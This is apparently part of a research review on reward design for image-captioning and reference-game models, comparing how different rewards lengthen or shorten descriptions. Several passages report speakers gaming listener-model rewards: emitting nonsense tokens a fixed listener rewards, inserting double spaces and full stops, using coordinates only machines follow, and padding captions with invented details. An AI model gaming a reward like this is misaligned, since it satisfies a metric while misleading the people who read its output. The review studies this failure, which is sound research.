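The final-hit and any-hit rules give every word the same reward, so "pink" gets no more than "looking". The other two rules can reward these words differently. Under shaping, the rewards for a whole description add up to $1 - d(g_T,b)/d(g_0,b)$, where $g_T$ is the last place. That total never exceeds 1, however many words the speaker uses.

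Before each update, Wright and Suhr rescale the rewards in a batch to run from −1 to 1. If a rule gives only 0s and 1s, a word that earned 0 now gets −1, which makes it less likely in future. The before-first-hit rule therefore penalizes every word that comes after the listener has found the target.

The any-hit rule probably favours longer descriptions, although this is an inference from the formula and no experiment isolates the effect. An extra word can't cancel an earlier hit, and it gives the listener another chance to pick the target, even by accident. If each word had an independent 10% chance of producing a hit, a 10-word description would produce at least one hit 65% of the time, and a 25-word description 93% of the time.

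### Results with human listeners

Wright and Suhr tested the descriptions on 200 photographs from each of four test sets. A speech synthesiser read each description aloud to three listeners, who clicked on the photograph, and a description counted as a success when at least two of them clicked inside the box. Before this training, Molmo's descriptions averaged 15.4 words, and listeners succeeded 75.2% of the time, taking 8.22 seconds from the start of the speech. With human-written descriptions, which averaged 3.4 words, they succeeded 92.5% of the time and took 3.87 seconds.

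| Reward rule | Trained with the ordinary listener | Trained with the gaze listener |
|---|---|---|
| Final hit | 86.0%, 18.1 words, 8.79 s | 77.7%, 11.0 words, 8.29 s |
| Any hit | 85.0%, 24.4 words, 11.26 s | 80.0%, 9.5 words, 7.04 s |
| Before first hit | 66.8%, 2.0 words, 3.98 s | 73.3%, 4.2 words, 4.86 s |
| Shaping | 73.9%, 4.4 words, 4.97 s | 75.5%, 4.0 words, 5.13 s |

Description length differs at least as much between reward rules as between listeners, although Wright and Suhr emphasise the contrast between listeners. The two rules that judge each word separately cut descriptions to between 2.0 and 4.4 words with either listener. The two rules that reward the whole description lengthened descriptions with the ordinary listener and shortened them with the gaze listener. Distinctiveness rewards therefore don't always lengthen descriptions, and their effect depends on both the rule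 and the listener.

The outcome reward with the ordinary listener produced the most successful speaker, raising success by 10.8 points while adding only 2.7 words and about half a second. The small increase in length fits the formula for penalised training, which predicts that a success-or-failure reward mostly preserves the starting model's usual output length.

The any-hit speaker trained with the same listener used six more words than the outcome-only speaker, but people took 2.5 seconds longer and succeeded slightly less often with it. This is the clearest case in the grid of a reward that produced words people didn't need.

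It is harder to explain why the gaze listener led to shorter descriptions under the same two rules. One likely reason is that its predicted gaze often leaves the target after reaching it. With the final-hit speaker, the gaze stayed on the target only 53% of the time after reaching it, whereas the ordinary listener stayed at least 86% of the time under every rule. If the reward depends on where the gaze ends, each word after the first hit risks losing the reward.

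That can't explain the any-hit result, since a hit is never lost under that rule. The gaze listener's trouble with long text may help explain that result instead. The listener had learned from short human descriptions and predicted more accurately on shorter ones, though Wright and Suhr say they can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

However, short training examples alone are not enough to shorten the speaker's descriptions. Wright and Suhr trained another listener to predict only the final place where a person looked, and its speaker averaged 21.5 words. With a third listener, trained to point using human descriptions from the same recordings, the speaker averaged 21.6 words. The shortening seems to require a listener that follows the description word by word.

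### Whether listeners needed the extra words

Two of the test sets are useful to compare. The target is the only prominent object in the picture in one set, while similar objects surround it in the other, where a cooperative speaker should say more.

| Speaker | One prominent object | Several similar objects |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.4 words, 93.5% | 5.0 words, 84.8% |
| Molmo before training | 15.6 words, 88.3% | 17.0 words, 62.8% |
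| Outcome reward, ordinary listener | 18.7 words, 92.0% | 18.4 words, 74.7% |
| Any hit, ordinary listener | 24.0 words, 90.7% | 24.7 words, 72.5% |
| Any hit, gaze listener | 9.9 words, 89.0% | 9.2 words, 65.8% |
| Shaping, gaze listener | 3.9 words, 90.3% | 3.6 words, 64.3% |

People used more than three times as many words when similar objects were present. None of the trained speakers adjusted its length much, although all could see the distractors. The outcome-only speaker wrote 18.7 words where people needed about one. The gaze-shaping speaker came close to human length on average, but its descriptions were slightly shorter when the listener needed more detail. It had learned to be brief in every case, and with similar objects in view its success was 20 points below that of human descriptions.

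Listeners' clicks point the same way. They could click before the speech had finished, and on pictures with one prominent object they did so in 63% of trials with the any-hit speaker trained with the ordinary listener, in 53% with the outcome-only speaker and in 10% with the gaze-shaping speaker. Many had evidently heard enough. (Some early clicks were probably guesses, and long speech leaves more time for them.)

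Wright and Suhr also counted unnecessary words by hand in 50 examples. They found an average of 13.35 per description for Molmo before training, 15.01 for the outcome-only speaker, 7.85 for gaze any-hit and 3.26 for gaze shaping. Each figure is between 80% and 90% of that speaker's average description length in the human tests, so gaze training reduced the number of unnecessary words much more than their share of the description. The standard must have been strict, because it leaves less than one necessary word in a typical four-word description, and many human descriptions would fail it too.

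One of the researchers labeled example descriptions from several speakers as well-specified, ambiguous or incorrect. The gaze-shaping speaker produced more ambiguous descriptions, while those from the outcome-only and gaze any-hit speakers were more often well specified. For a bowl of sauce, the gaze-shaping speaker wrote "Bottom-left", while a person wrote "bowl on bottom left".

A simpler change to the reward shortened descriptions almost as much as gaze did. Wright and Suhr repeated the outcome-only training but subtracted 0.05 from the reward for every word or piece of a word except the end marker. They tested this speaker only with a machine listener, Qwen2.5-VL, which had to draw a box that closely matched the target's. The penalty cut average length from 19.7 words to 9.5 but lowered success only from 61.9% to 61.1%. Success before any training was 45.7%, so with Qwen as the listener,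 the speaker kept nearly all of its gain while using about half as many words. The gaze any-hit speaker averaged 8.9 words and reached 51.8% in the same test.

Qwen's results don't always carry over to people. Qwen did better with the gaze speaker trained on the before-first-hit rule than with the one trained on the any-hit rule, but people did almost seven points worse. Wright and Suhr suspect that the before-first-hit rule rewards lucky hits, since the predicted gaze stayed on the target after reaching it only 37% of the time, the lowest figure for any speaker.

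After training to imitate fewer than a hundred human descriptions, Molmo averaged 3.3 words per description, and Qwen succeeded 60.3% of the time. Every gaze-trained speaker wrote longer descriptions and was less successful. Half of the test sets came from the same collection as the human descriptions, which favours imitation, but where such examples exist, a small number can teach brevity. Further training with gaze rewards made the imitation-trained Molmo worse.

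### The same reward with other starting models

Wright and Suhr repeated part of the experiment with two other speakers, and the outcome reward made one speaker's descriptions longer and the other's shorter. LLaVA-1.5's descriptions grew from 6.2 words to 12.1, while Qwen's success rose from 28.3% to 53.0%. PaliGemma's shrank from 3.1 words to 1.6, and success rose from 31.8% to 42.9%. Even training with the gaze listener didn't always shorten descriptions. Under the any-hit rule, PaliGemma's grew to 8.0 words. The researchers had kept the settings they chose for Molmo, including the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and they blame the lack of tuning. Whatever the cause, the reward alone doesn't determine whether descriptions get longer or shorter.

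A much wordier starting model gives a stronger counterexample. In *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication*, Tang, Mao and Suhr (2024) placed a speaker and a listener at different points in a simulated room containing three balls. The speaker saw the target in blue, but the listener saw all three balls in red, so the speaker had to describe the target's location. LLaVA-1.5's descriptions initially averaged 61.1 tokens, and people chose the right ball 59.7% of the time.

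Tang and colleagues collected listeners' choices for 200 of these descriptions and tried several training rules, none of which penalized length. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure cut the average description to 54.6 tokens with human listeners' choices and to 41.7 with a model's. Human success rose in both cases. Under the best rule, when a listener picked the wrong ball, training also made the speaker more likely to write that description for the ball the listener chose and less likely to write it for the intended one. With human choices, this rule cut the average length to 15.6 tokens, close to the human average of 15.8, and raised success to 69.2%.

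The trained speaker also described positions from the listener's viewpoint in 20.6% of the analysed descriptions, compared with 3.2%. That may explain some of the shortening, because "on your left" takes fewer words than describing the furniture. People describing the same scenes still succeeded more often than the trained speaker, at 91.3%, although its descriptions were now about as short as theirs.

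### Rewarding success and brevity together

In all these games, each description stands alone. People who keep talking about the same things usually shorten their descriptions, for example from "the eighth floor patio of the computer science building" to "the patio", but models without special training mostly don't. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested which rewards would lead models to shorten their descriptions this way.

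The game uses four pictures, either photographs or tangrams (abstract figures made from puzzle pieces). Each picture is the target five times, for 20 turns in all, and both players can see the earlier descriptions and guesses. The speaker is Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight vision-language model from Google. In training, the listener is a second Gemma model.

Vaduguru and colleagues train on pairs of descriptions instead of a numerical reward. At each turn, the speaker writes four descriptions of the target, and the listener guesses from each. They take the shortest description that leads to a correct guess as the preferred one and pair it with every description that is longer or that fails. Training then makes the preferred description in each pair more probable relative to the other.

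Suppose the four descriptions have 12, 7, 9 and 5 words, and only the first two succeed. The main version of the training, which uses both success and cost, ranks the seven-word description above the other three. A success-only version ranks both the 12-word and seven-word descriptions above the two failures, but does not compare the two successes with each other. A cost-only version ranks the shorter description higher in every pair, so the five-word description ranks first even though it fails.

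With human listeners, the success-plus-cost speaker shortened its messages by 41% over the photograph games, while success rose by about 15%. In the tangram games, length fell by 29% and success rose by 27%. No training pair compared a description with one from an earlier turn. The messages presumably got shorter because a listener who remembers earlier turns can succeed with shorter descriptions as the game goes on. In one photograph game, the speaker stopped mentioning kites, which appeared in two of the pictures and so didn't help tell them apart.

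The speaker rewarded only for success was more accurate, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7% over the game. It had learned to reuse earlier wording, which helps listeners, but it repeated whole messages instead of shortening them. This is evidence that a success reward does not remove redundant words. It is weaker evidence that the reward adds them, because the increase is small and is measured from the speaker's own first turns, not from the model before training.

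Vaduguru and colleagues used only model listeners to test the cost-only speaker. When GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, played the photograph games with this speaker's short messages, its accuracy was close to the 25% it would get by guessing.

They also timed people from when a description appeared until they clicked, which included reading time. By the last repetition of a picture, people responded faster to the success-plus-cost speaker than to speakers that didn't adapt, by 52% for photographs and 35% for tangrams. Comparing accuracy alone would have favoured the success-only speaker and missed this benefit. In the photograph games, though, people didn't clearly prefer the success-plus-cost speaker, and they rated all the speakers highly for ease and speed.

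A charge on words can also damage the language. Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, replaced pictures with text. A small speaker model summarises a passage, and a listener model must answer a question about the passage from the summary alone. The speaker doesn't know the question, which puts it in much the same position as a captioner that can't see the distractors. For a summary $s$ of passage $c$, the speaker's score is

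$$(1-\lambda)\,A - \lambda\,\frac{|s|}{|c|}$$

where $A$ measures how well the listener's answer matches the correct one, the fraction is the length of the summary relative to the passage, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

With no penalty, answers improved and summaries grew from about 50% of the passage's length to over 70%. The speaker was moving towards copying the whole passage, which would give the listener all the information in it, but it never got that far in the main runs. Once $\lambda$ reached 0.5, summary length and answer quality both fell below their starting levels. The text became telegraphic because the speaker dropped small grammatical words such as "the" and "of". Stöpler and colleagues had already found that removing such words from the passages barely affected the listener, so the speaker would lose little reward by dropping them.

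They then replaced the length penalty with a penalty on how surprising the listener model found the text, which applies to clipped, ungrammatical text as well as long text. The speaker kept much more of its normal grammar, and answers did not fall below their starting quality until $\lambda$ reached 0.9. The models were small and trained for only 240 steps, but the comparison suggests that word count is a crude measure of the listener's effort.

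### Descriptions that only a machine listener understands

Training on a listener model's reward can also cause language drift, the problem that made some captions more useful to a model than to people. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) measured it in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, using a game with two clip-art scenes. A speaker and listener that learned together from the reward alone, without any human language, succeeded 98% of the time. People given the same messages were right half the time, no better than guessing.

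Starting from a captioner that already wrote English reduced the problem but didn't remove it. People succeeded 78% of the time with the captioner's original descriptions. After the captioner was trained on the listener's reward, people succeeded only 62% of the time, while the listener trained alongside it succeeded 82% of the time. Adding a penalty for drifting from the starting model raised people's success rate to 69%. People succeeded 86% of the time with a different design, which left the captioner unchanged and used the reward only to learn which of 20 candidate captions to send.

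Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift. In structural drift, the text stops being grammatical, as when one speaker wrote "camping" over and over. In semantic drift, words change meaning, as when "tree" is used for the ground. Pragmatic drift can occur even when the language is fluent and true. To show this, they let a speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target. As they let reward training change more of both models, the listener's success rose from 88% to 96% while people's fell from 92% to 88%. In one game the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A person could only guess which scene was meant, but the trained listener picked the right one, presumably through an association it had learned that people don't share.

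Keeping the listener fixed prevents such private agreements, but a speaker can still exploit the listener's mistakes. *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021) trained speakers to describe coloured shapes to a fixed listener. A speaker that could use any of about 51,000 tokens, instead of only the 15 relevant ones, succeeded 98% of the time with that listener but 37% of the time with a new one, compared with 33% for guessing. Only about 1% of its tokens came from the vocabulary of shapes and colours. The fixed listener made confident predictions from nonsense it had never seen in training, so the speaker received a high reward for producing nonsense.

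Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging the judgments of up to 30 separately trained listeners. The listeners agreed about normal descriptions but disagreed about strange ones, so averaging lowered the reward for strange descriptions. With 30 listeners, 48% of the speaker's tokens were relevant, and the speaker did far better with new listeners.

Modern speakers show milder forms of this. In the Wright and Suhr experiment, the speaker trained by shaping with the ordinary listener put double spaces in 53% of its descriptions, sometimes in the middle of a word, which garbled the synthesised speech. People requested the written text in 9% of its trials, versus 4% for the gaze-shaping speaker. Other speakers broke their descriptions into strings of tiny sentences. Wright and Suhr suspect that the extra spaces and full stops give the listener model more chances to find the target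 without adding meaning. Under the before-first-hit rule, just under 1% of descriptions for the ordinary listener contained only coordinates, which Molmo can follow but people can't.

Drift can also affect the reasoning that a model writes before an answer. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that rewarding verifiably correct answers sets no upper limit on this drift. However, when they tested three small models, the drift exceeded that from imitation training only in the two models for which the maths task was new.

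## Rewards for complete captions

A distinctiveness reward depends on whether a listener can use the caption to pick out the right picture. Since 2025, researchers have also trained captioners with rewards for completeness, which depend on how much of the picture the caption conveys. These rewards need no distractors, and some captioners trained on them write very long captions.

In CapRL, Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025) reward a caption for being useful to another model. According to *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a language model that can't see the image reads the caption and answers questions about the image, and the accuracy of its answers is the reward. Other systems reward the captioner for covering the facts in a reference caption written by a person or a strong model.

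### How coverage differs from distinctiveness

Suppose the target photograph and its nine distractors all show kitchens with sinks. A distinctiveness reward gives a caption no credit for mentioning the sink, because the word fits every picture equally well. A question-answering reward does give credit for it if one of the questions is about the sink.

A question-answering reward also keeps rising until the caption covers everything the questions might ask about. Suppose there are 20 equally likely questions, each about a different fact and each with four possible answers. The answering model is right when the caption contains the fact, and otherwise guesses right a quarter of the time. Each fact in the caption then adds 0.0375 to the expected reward, whether it is the first or the twentieth. With a distinctiveness reward like DiscriTune's, further details add almost nothing once the listener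 model is nearly certain of the target.

In both cases, though, the captioner usually writes without knowing what the listener will need, so the safest policy is to mention everything. The summarising model that Stöpler and colleagues trained couldn't see the questions either, and its summaries got longer when extra words weren't penalised.

### Three views of caption quality

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple, 2026) argues that researchers judge captions in three ways, and that training for one tends to hurt the others. On the utility view, a good caption lets another model answer questions about the image, which CaptionQA measures. On the correctness-and-completeness view, a good caption makes true claims and covers what a reference caption covers, which DCScore measures. On the arena view, a good caption wins when a judge compares it with another caption. CapArena tests this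 with a model as the judge, and one such judge ranked captioners much as humans did, with a correlation of 0.94.

The table compares three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open-weight model, with four proprietary models.

| Captioner | DCScore | CaptionQA | Arena score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B before this training | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| CapRL | 48.6 | 82.6 | −50.6 | 403 |
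| BalCapRL | 50.8 | 75.0 | −3.8 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 45.8 | 78.7 | 10.3 | 83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 59.9 | 83.9 | 81.2 | 197 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.5 | 89.2 | 82.2 | 220 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.8 | 90.0 | 79.8 | 362 |

CapRL's captions are about three times as long as the starting model's, though Ye and colleagues don't say whether they measured length in words or tokens. The captions are much more useful for answering questions, but the arena judge rates them lower. Ye and colleagues blame the question-answering reward, but they tested CapRL's released model, whose training data and settings may also have differed from theirs.

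Length alone can't explain CapRL's low arena score, since Gemini 3.1 Pro writes captions almost as long and does very well. CapRL's captions have other faults, such as invented details. One photograph shows a statue with a bird on its head and, at the edge, a stone hand reaching towards the bird. CapRL's caption, a long numbered list, says the hand is gloved and suggests that it belongs to a gardener. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VCap*, point out that a question-answering reward doesn't penalise an invented detail that no question covers. They add that question writers favour obvious facts, so the choice of questions matters for this reward much as the choice of distractors does for a distinctiveness reward.

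### BalCapRL's three rewards and its length gate

BalCapRL replaces the questions with three rewards. A judge model first splits both the caption and a reference caption by GPT-5-mini into short, separate claims.

- The precision reward is the share of the caption's claims that pass two tests. The claim must be true of the image, and it must concern something a person could point to. "A red door" passes if the door is there, while "adds depth" fails whatever the picture shows.
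- The recall reward is the share of the reference caption's claims that the new caption covers.
- The language reward is the average of the judge's ratings for clarity, fluency and coherence. The judge marks clarity down for repetition and for unnecessary detail that obscures the meaning.

Despite its name, the precision reward doesn't discourage extra detail. If eight of ten claims pass, precision is 0.80, and one more true claim about a visible object raises it to 9/11, or 0.82. The recall reward never falls when a caption adds something. Only the language reward can restrain a caption that keeps adding true, visible details, and Ye and colleagues attach a length gate to it. If $\rho$ is the caption's length in tokens divided by the reference caption's length, the language reward becomes

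$$\tilde{R}_{\text{lang}} = \begin{cases} R_{\text{lang}} & \text{if } 0.5 \le \rho \le 2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A caption can therefore be anywhere from half to twice as long as the reference without losing any reward. That range depends on how much GPT-5-mini wrote about the picture, not on what a reader needs.

The way the rewards are combined also matters. At each training step, the captioner writes eight captions of the same image, and training favours the better ones. If the three rewards were added unscaled, a precise but incomplete caption could score the same as a complete but careless one. Ye and colleagues therefore rescale each reward across the eight captions before adding them. Without this step, the trained captioner did worse than the starting model on all three tests.

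### Which part makes captions longer

By removing one part at a time, Ye and colleagues provide a cleaner test than the comparison with CapRL.

| Version of BalCapRL | DCScore | CaptionQA | Arena score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| No recall reward | 51.8 | 74.9 | −19.3 | 152 |
| No language reward | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |
| No length gate | 39.0 | 71.6 | −32.5 | 81 |
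| No pointing rule | 39.2 | 63.5 | −85.7 | 240 |

(The full version here weights the three rewards equally, unlike the one in the earlier comparison. Ye and colleagues also report an arena score of −19.0 for what appears to be the same version, so a gap of seven points means little.)

The recall reward made captions about a third longer but barely raised either measure of content. This is the closest these experiments come to showing that a completeness reward, on its own, produces unneeded words.

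Removing the language reward also disables the gate, which acts only on that reward. Without them, caption length rose to 375, close to CapRL's, and the arena score fell to −51.0, about the same as CapRL's. Removing only the gate shortened captions to 81. Ye and colleagues suspect that the model was avoiding mistakes by saying less. The gate has both a lower and an upper limit because an upper limit alone didn't help. Captions still averaged 80 when they were limited to three times the reference length with no lower limit.

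With the lower limit fixed at half the reference length, raising the upper limit from one to three times the reference length increased the average caption length from 121 to 313. The CaptionQA score rose by only 1.9 points, and the arena score fell by 45. Raising the upper limit further did not improve the CaptionQA score any more.

Without the pointing rule, the captioner learned to fill its captions with commentary. Its caption for a photograph of three stone blocks included praise for the "balance and harmony" of their arrangement and the calm that the picture evokes. But the rule also gives no credit for reasonable inferences that nobody can point to, such as "family", which the judge's instructions list as a claim that fails.

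### Invented facts and missing facts

Adding claims to a caption can make it more complete, but each added claim could be wrong. *ClaimDiff-RL* measures both invented and missing facts on 160 images with human-written captions. It counts a fact as invented if the image contradicts it, and as missing if the human caption includes it but the model's caption doesn't.

In one version of the training, a judge gave each caption a single score out of ten. The captioner soon invented less, but it also wrote much shorter captions and left out more facts. The judge's instructions were to penalise invention more than omission and not to reward length by itself, so a captioner can score well by saying little. A reward that includes completeness can therefore shorten captions if it penalises mistakes heavily enough.

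*ClaimDiff-RL* replaces the single score with a list of errors. The judge finds the differences between the new caption and a reference caption, checks each one against the image, and records any error in either caption. False claims count as the most severe errors, followed by omissions and then faults of style. When all errors had equal weight, captions averaged 2.18 invented facts and 0.49 missing ones. These averages changed to 1.60 and 0.76 with weights of 1, 1.25 and 1.6, and to 1.32 and 0.92 with weights of 1, 1.5 and 2. Across this range, the captioner left out one more fact for every two fewer it invented.

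Those figures come from a reward that compares the two captions' errors. If the judge finds $D$ differences, $E_A$ is the weighted number of errors in the new caption, $E_B$ is the number in the reference caption, and $W$ is the largest weight, then

$$R = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{E_A - E_B}{W D}$$

When a new caption includes a true detail that the reference caption lacks, the detail counts as an error of omission in the reference and raises the reward. For example, if the captions differ in ten places, with four errors in the new caption and three in the reference, the reward with equal weights is 0.45. Adding two more true details that the reference lacks brings the totals to twelve differences and five reference errors, which raises the reward to 0.54. Of the rewards that *ClaimDiff-RL* compares, this one kept captions longest. A variant that counts only the new caption's errors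 produced somewhat shorter and more cautious captions.

Neither variant penalises length directly. The judge treats repetition as an error, and a separate rule allows a caption one hedging phrase, such as "possibly", for every 90 words and cuts the reward by about 10% for each extra one. These rules discourage padding and evasion, but not true details that nobody needs. When testing the captioners, the researchers asked for 200 to 300 words.

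### A reward for stating every fact

VCap goes furthest towards completeness. A judge model compares the caption with a reference caption, checks the disagreements against the image, and gives scores from 0 to 10 for correctness, completeness and text quality. The reward is 0.05 times the correctness score, plus 0.04 times the completeness score, plus 0.01 times the text quality score. Conciseness is one of several factors in text quality, which makes up only a tenth of the reward.

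Lu and colleagues analyse completeness with an idealised test. Suppose an image contains $N$ facts, the reference caption mentions $m$ of them at random, and the new caption states $c$ of them correctly. The chance that the new caption covers everything in the reference is

$$P = \prod_{i=0}^{m-1} \frac{c-i}{N-i}$$

If the image contains 100 facts and the reference contains five of them, a caption that includes 50 facts passes 3% of the time, one that includes 95 passes 77% of the time, and only one that includes all 100 is sure to pass. Adding the last five facts therefore raises the chance of passing far more than adding the fifty-first to fifty-fifth. The judge's actual scores may not follow this curve, but in theory the best caption includes every visible fact.

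Lu and colleagues see it as an advantage that a short reference caption doesn't limit how much the captioner learns to say. They train in two rounds, and the captioner from the first round writes the reference captions for the second. If those references contain more facts, the pressure to be complete increases. In the idealised test, a caption with 90 of the 100 facts passes 58% of the time against a five-fact reference and 33% against a ten-fact one.

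To check the results, people confirmed or rejected the errors that a model had found in captions of 500 images.

| Captioner | Average words | Confirmed omissions | Confirmed false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCap | 1,511 | 4,137 | 494 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 497 | 4,289 | 442 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 446 | 6,964 | 576 |
| GPT-5.4 | 372 | 7,997 | 996 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 351 | 9,749 | 593 |

VCap had the fewest omissions and ranked first overall. The ranking is based on factual errors, and nobody rated how easy the captions were to read. Seed 2.0 Pro missed only 4% more facts with a third of the words. The comparison even favours VCap, because the model looked for omissions by comparing each caption with the other four. It therefore checked Seed's captions against VCap's 1,511 words, but had only shorter captions to check VCap's against.

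One sample caption suggests that some of the added words were commentary on the picture, which shows a flowering tree in front of a plain building, with three people walking past. The model described it in four paragraphs before training. After two rounds of training, its caption was longer and included remarks on the picture's "slightly voyeuristic perspective", which BalCapRL's pointing rule would have excluded.

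### When the reader is a machine

Few people would want to read 1,500 words about a street, but many captions are for machines. Lu and colleagues mention their use in search, training data and the reasoning of AI agents, and *Re³Cap* (Jia, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds image generation and question answering. A program can search a long caption almost instantly, and without the image it can't recover a detail that the caption left out. For search, then, a very long caption may be no more informative than Grice's maxim allows. Long captions still take computing power to process, and Lu and colleagues warn that their errors can spread unnoticed into models trained on them.

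CapRL's score on CaptionQA is the best evidence for this defence, but the gain didn't come from length alone. BalCapRL without its language reward produced captions nearly as long and scored 76.3, compared with CapRL's 82.6. Training on questions probably taught CapRL which facts a questioner is likely to want.

A caption can lose most of its words and remain as useful to a machine reader. In *A Glance Is All You Need*, a language model answered multiple-choice questions about images from captions alone. With captions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which averaged 348 words, it got 60.0% right. After Qwen was trained further, its captions averaged 115 words and the language model got 59.9% right, while the share of claims that a judge found accurate rose from 79% to 85%. The training resembled a distinctiveness reward, since the captioner had to pick out each image from the others in its batch. But it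 scored the captioner's internal representation of the image before the captioner wrote any text, so extra words couldn't raise the score.

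## How much released models say

Most people use released models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers trained them as general assistants and, as far as outsiders can tell, without a distinctiveness reward. If these models also say too much, something other than a distinctiveness reward can make output wordy.

### Describing one object in a photograph

Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*, ran a reference game on 1,485 photographs, each with one target object. About two-thirds of the photographs showed other objects of the same kind. People described each target three times in writing and twice aloud. The default instruction asked models for a description that would distinguish the target from everything else in the picture. The "brief" instruction also told them to be as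 concise as possible while still identifying the target.

Listeners then saw the photograph without the target marked. They could click on an object, report several possible matches or say that they couldn't find it. For descriptions that identified the target, annotators marked the parts that helped to locate it, and every other word counted as irrelevant. This standard is fairer than the shortest sufficient phrase because a redundant colour word could count as relevant if it helped the search.

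People's spoken descriptions led listeners to the target 92.2% of the time, and 9.2% of the words in those descriptions were irrelevant. For written descriptions, the figures were 89.3% and 7.3%. The table gives the results for GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024) and four open models.

| Speaker | Success, default | Irrelevant words, default | Success, brief | Irrelevant words, brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
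| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 89.8% | 51.7% | 52.8% |
| XComposer | 52.2% | 92.8% | 51.7% | 80.4% |
| LLaVA-13B | 46.4% | 91.9% | 32.5% | 49.7% |
| MiniCPM-V | 45.1% | 93.0% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| CogVLM-Grounding | 26.7% | 26.4% | 33.5% | 29.9% |

GPT-4o was the most successful model, but it gave both too much information and too little. When its default descriptions failed, it was usually because they fit several objects. It succeeded 83% of the time when the target was the only object of its kind, but only 48% of the time when there were others of the same kind. People did about equally well in both cases.

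The instruction to be brief removed some words that listeners needed. It lowered GPT-4o's success by about 3 points when the target was the only one of its kind and by about 11 points when it wasn't. Brevity alone also doesn't show that a speaker is cooperative. CogVLM-Grounding used the fewest irrelevant words under both instructions, but listeners found its targets only about a third of the time at best.

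Much of the excess is detail that a distinctiveness reward is unlikely to produce. One model's description of a fire truck added that such vehicles are "typically used by firefighters for rescue operations". That is true of any fire truck, so it doesn't help a listener choose between two of them. A distinctiveness reward would give it almost no credit, but would reward a detail such as "farthest from the camera", which one human description used.

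People relied heavily on location, while the models tended to combine visual features such as colour and shape. Ma and colleagues also tested people and models with drawings of two objects, in which the target was always smaller, lighter, squarer and further left than the other. People chose the word for a feature more often as the researchers made that feature more conspicuous, but the probabilities that three LLaVA models assigned to the same words changed much less. A speaker who doesn't notice which difference stands out has to list several in case one helps.

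People's descriptions were the most useful to listeners by a wide margin, but their written ones averaged only 70.4 on CLIP's similarity score, compared with 76.6 for GPT-4o's brief descriptions and 80.8 for its default ones. Training on that score alone would therefore push a model away from the way people describe objects. However, the score doesn't take distractors into account, so this isn't evidence about a full distinctiveness reward.

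### Repeated games

Researchers have tested somewhat newer models in repeated games, where the same targets keep coming up. People shorten their descriptions as the game goes on. Released models mostly don't do this on their own, but Vaduguru and colleagues trained a model to do it by rewarding both success and brevity.

In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) had five models describe four similar pictures six times each, with GPT-4 as the listener. When told only the rules of the game, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Opus wrote longer messages in later rounds. The two open models, IDEFICS and LLaVA-1.5, kept their messages about the same length, mostly by repeating themselves.

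Hua and Artzi then made the instructions more explicit in three steps:

- The first added Grice's maxim of quantity and a hint that the listener's needs might change. GPT-4 and Claude shortened their messages, though GPT-4 did so far less than people do.
- The second told the models to make their messages shorter and shorter. Gemini now did so too, but all three kept introducing new words, so the listener had to interpret each description afresh.
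- The third also told them to reuse words from earlier messages. All three then settled on short, stable labels, as people do without being told.

The last instruction is so specific to this game that Hua and Artzi don't expect it to work elsewhere. Neither open model shortened its messages when asked directly to do so.

In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Two copies of the model took turns describing a shape on a board of 20 tangram pieces. The researchers compared 45 such pairs with recordings of 42 human pairs playing the same game. Neither group was told to be brief.

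GPT-5 averaged about 59 tokens per turn, compared with about 7 for people. People took more turns to reach an answer, so comparing whole rounds is fairer. Based on the corpus totals, GPT-5 used about 129 tokens per round and people used about 21. Despite the extra words, GPT-5's pairs succeeded in 95.0% of rounds, compared with 99.8% for people. People arrived at labels like "the batman", while GPT-5 was still writing "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch".

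By the last part of a session, people used about 30% as many content words per round as at the start, while GPT-5 still used about 90%. GPT-5 also made more errors in later rounds. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-5, because a session ended whenever a model revealed the target's label. Its sessions averaged 20 rounds, compared with 78 for people, so it had less time to shorten its descriptions. But people had already begun to shorten theirs the second time they described a shape, and GPT-5 shortened its second descriptions much less.

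Wang and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5's wording depended on its partner. They matched rounds in which players who had never played together described the same piece at a similar stage. About 98% of GPT-5's turns shared wording with the other player's, whether or not the two had played together. Human partners shared far more wording than human strangers did. GPT-5 apparently described the shape in much the same way regardless of what the listener already knew.

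The researchers tried 12 combinations of GPT-5's reasoning and verbosity settings and picked the one that identified targets best without breaking the rules. That combination used medium verbosity, so the 59 tokens are partly a result of their choice of settings. No person had to read the descriptions.

*Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* (Tan, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that models can learn what a partner's shorthand means, so a failure to understand short descriptions probably isn't why they write long ones. Four open models were given transcripts of human games with 12 tangrams. Without the earlier rounds, the models did only slightly better than the 8% expected from guessing. With those rounds included, accuracy rose to about 80%, although one model did much worse in later rounds. Being able to learn a partner's shorthand doesn't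 make models use shorthand themselves.

### Dense descriptions and padded ones

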